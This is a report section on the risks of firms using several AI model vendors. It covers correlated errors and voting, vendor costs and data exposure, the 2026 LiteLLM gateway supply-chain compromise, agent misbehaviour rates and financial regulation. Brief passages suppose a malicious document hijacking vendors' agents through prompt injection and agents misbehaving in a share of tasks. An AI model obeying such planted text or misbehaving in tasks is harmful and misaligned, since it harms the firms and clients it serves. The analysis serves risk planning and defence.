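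The problem arises partly because models make the same mistakes. On the Colombian law questions, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but it is hard to know which model to trust on a given question.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, derives a limit on the accuracy of a system that has to pick one of its models' answers. If β is the share of questions on which all the models are wrong, the system can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Correlations between pairs of models do not determine β. For example, if three models are each wrong on half of all questions and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none.

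Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. The best model solved 83.6% of them, and all 67 failed on 5.2%. Choosing the right model for each problem could therefore raise the score to 94.8%, but firms may not be able to choose that well. On another set of questions, Chen tried four ways of predicting which model would be right, and the most successful captured only 9% of the possible gain.

Chen tested models on the same 79 science questions in two formats. At least one model got each question right when the questions were multiple choice, but there were 10 that every model got wrong when it had to write its own answer. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make voting look more promising than it would be in office work.

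Voting works better when the models are about equally good. In one such test, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. A firm can also use disagreement to choose which answers a person should check, but this could create a lot of work. Nananukul and Kejriwal's 12 models were all correct on 47% of questions and all wrong on 3.5%, so a person would have had to check about half. A vote among fewer, better models would produce fewer disagreements.

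### What a second vendor costs

Preparing a second model for a job takes much the same engineering as replacing the first, and replacing a model took most firms in VentureBeat's survey weeks or more. A firm with failover does this work before any emergency and must repeat some of it whenever either vendor retires a version.

Running the tests twice is cheap by comparison. Nananukul and Kejriwal paid about $61 to put their 3,076 questions to 12 models, and Xiang and colleagues estimate that repeating their whole experiment would cost $225. Most of the expense is probably people's time, because someone has to write realistic tests and judge answers that a program can't score.

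Using several vendors also exposes the firm's data to more companies. A backup vendor receives only the requests it handles during outages and drills, but a vendor whose model reviews another's work receives everything it checks, and vendors whose models vote on answers each receive every question. If leaks are rare and unrelated, sending everything to three equally careful vendors roughly triples the chance of a leak compared with using one. The firm would also have to check three sets of data storage rules against its promises to clients.

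Extra agents give attackers more ways in, because each needs accounts and access to tools. Suppose a malicious document has a 5% chance of taking control of any one vendor's agent. If agents from three vendors read it, and their weaknesses are independent, the chance that it takes control of at least one is about 14%. Correlation helps the firm here, because the chance would stay at 5% if all three agents had identical weaknesses.

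### The gateway as a single point of failure

Failover and voting usually depend on a gateway. If the gateway stops, the firm loses access to every vendor at once. The gateway also typically holds the keys to all the firm's vendor accounts, so an attacker who breaks into it may gain access to all of them.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that attackers published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) of its widely used open-source gateway on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The first appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026. The malicious code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM, but the company advised everyone who had installed or upgraded through PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their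 systems.

The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software. In *Security Townhall Updates (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026)*, LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief explain that the company had not pinned Trivy's version, and that a compromised copy ran during a scan. All the steps in LiteLLM's build process shared one environment, so this copy could read the passwords for publishing new releases.

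Pinning protected many of LiteLLM's customers. The company's official Docker image, a ready-to-run package of the gateway and its components, was safe because it used fixed versions. Firms that stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier were also safe. Other firms could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks include it as a component, as many Java programs did with Log4j.

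LiteLLM has since replaced its credentials, separated the steps of its build process and begun signing its Docker images so customers can check where they came from. A firm can also protect itself by pinning its gateway to a fixed version, setting spending limits on the keys stored there, and keeping a tested direct connection to at least one vendor for its most important work.

### When the second model is less safe

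A second vendor can also increase misbehaviour. Suppose a firm gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day, and model A misbehaves in 1% of tasks and model B in 5%. (Gray Swan found larger gaps between some frontier models.) If A does all the work, the firm can expect 10 incidents a day. If the firm divides the work equally, it can expect 30, with five from A and 25 from B.

Splitting the work does limit the damage on a bad day. If a faulty update made A misbehave in 40% of tasks, a firm using only A would have 400 incidents that day, while a firm that split the work would have 225. But the split adds 20 incidents on every normal day and prevents 175 on each of A's bad days, so it reduces the total only if A has a bad day more than about one day in ten. If B has bad days too, the case for splitting is weaker still. A firm might accept the higher average if its staff could handle 225 incidents in a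 day but not 400.

The firm could also use B only as a backup. If B handled 0.5% of tasks, the average would rise from 10 incidents a day to 10.2. Or B could review A's work without being able to change it. If it caught 30% of A's incidents in time, seven a day would remain. In this example, B is more useful as a backup or reviewer than it would be handling half the tasks.

### What financial regulators require

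Financial firms have to plan for losing important suppliers, including AI vendors. A survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53% of UK financial firms' high-materiality systems, broadly the systems that matter most to the business (reported in Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. For technology services that support critical or important functions, a firm must have an exit strategy that covers the supplier's failure, a decline in service quality and the end of the contract. It must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data, and test the plan. Before signing a contract, the firm must also consider whether the supplier would be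 hard to replace. A hosted model that approves loans would probably fall under these rules. The rules don't require a bank to keep a second model running, but a bank that would need six months to replace its model might struggle to show that it could leave its supplier without disruption.

Britain also supervises some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The first four were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose cloud services came under the regime on 13 July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*). In November the Treasury added five more, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority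 and the FCA jointly oversee these companies.

Banks remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for disruption even after a supplier is designated, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. A bank that uses Claude through Amazon's cloud may benefit from regulators' supervision of Amazon, but that supervision would not have kept Fable 5 running in June 2026.

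The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* in October 2025. The report suggests indicators that authorities can use to track firms' reliance on AI. According to an FSB press release (2025), a case study on AI suppliers covers how critical they are, how concentrated the market is and how easily firms could replace them. The FSB's work is not binding, so it affects firms only if national regulators act on it.

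These measures mostly concern whether a service keeps running. DORA goes slightly further by requiring exit strategies to allow for a decline in quality, which gives banks a reason to test for silent failures. The UK regime requires designated suppliers to manage changes to their services, which could cover updates to a model they host. But neither sets a standard for how a model should behave or requires a bank to check whether its backup makes the same mistakes, so a bank could have a well-tested plan for switching to a model that wrongly rejects the same loan applicants.
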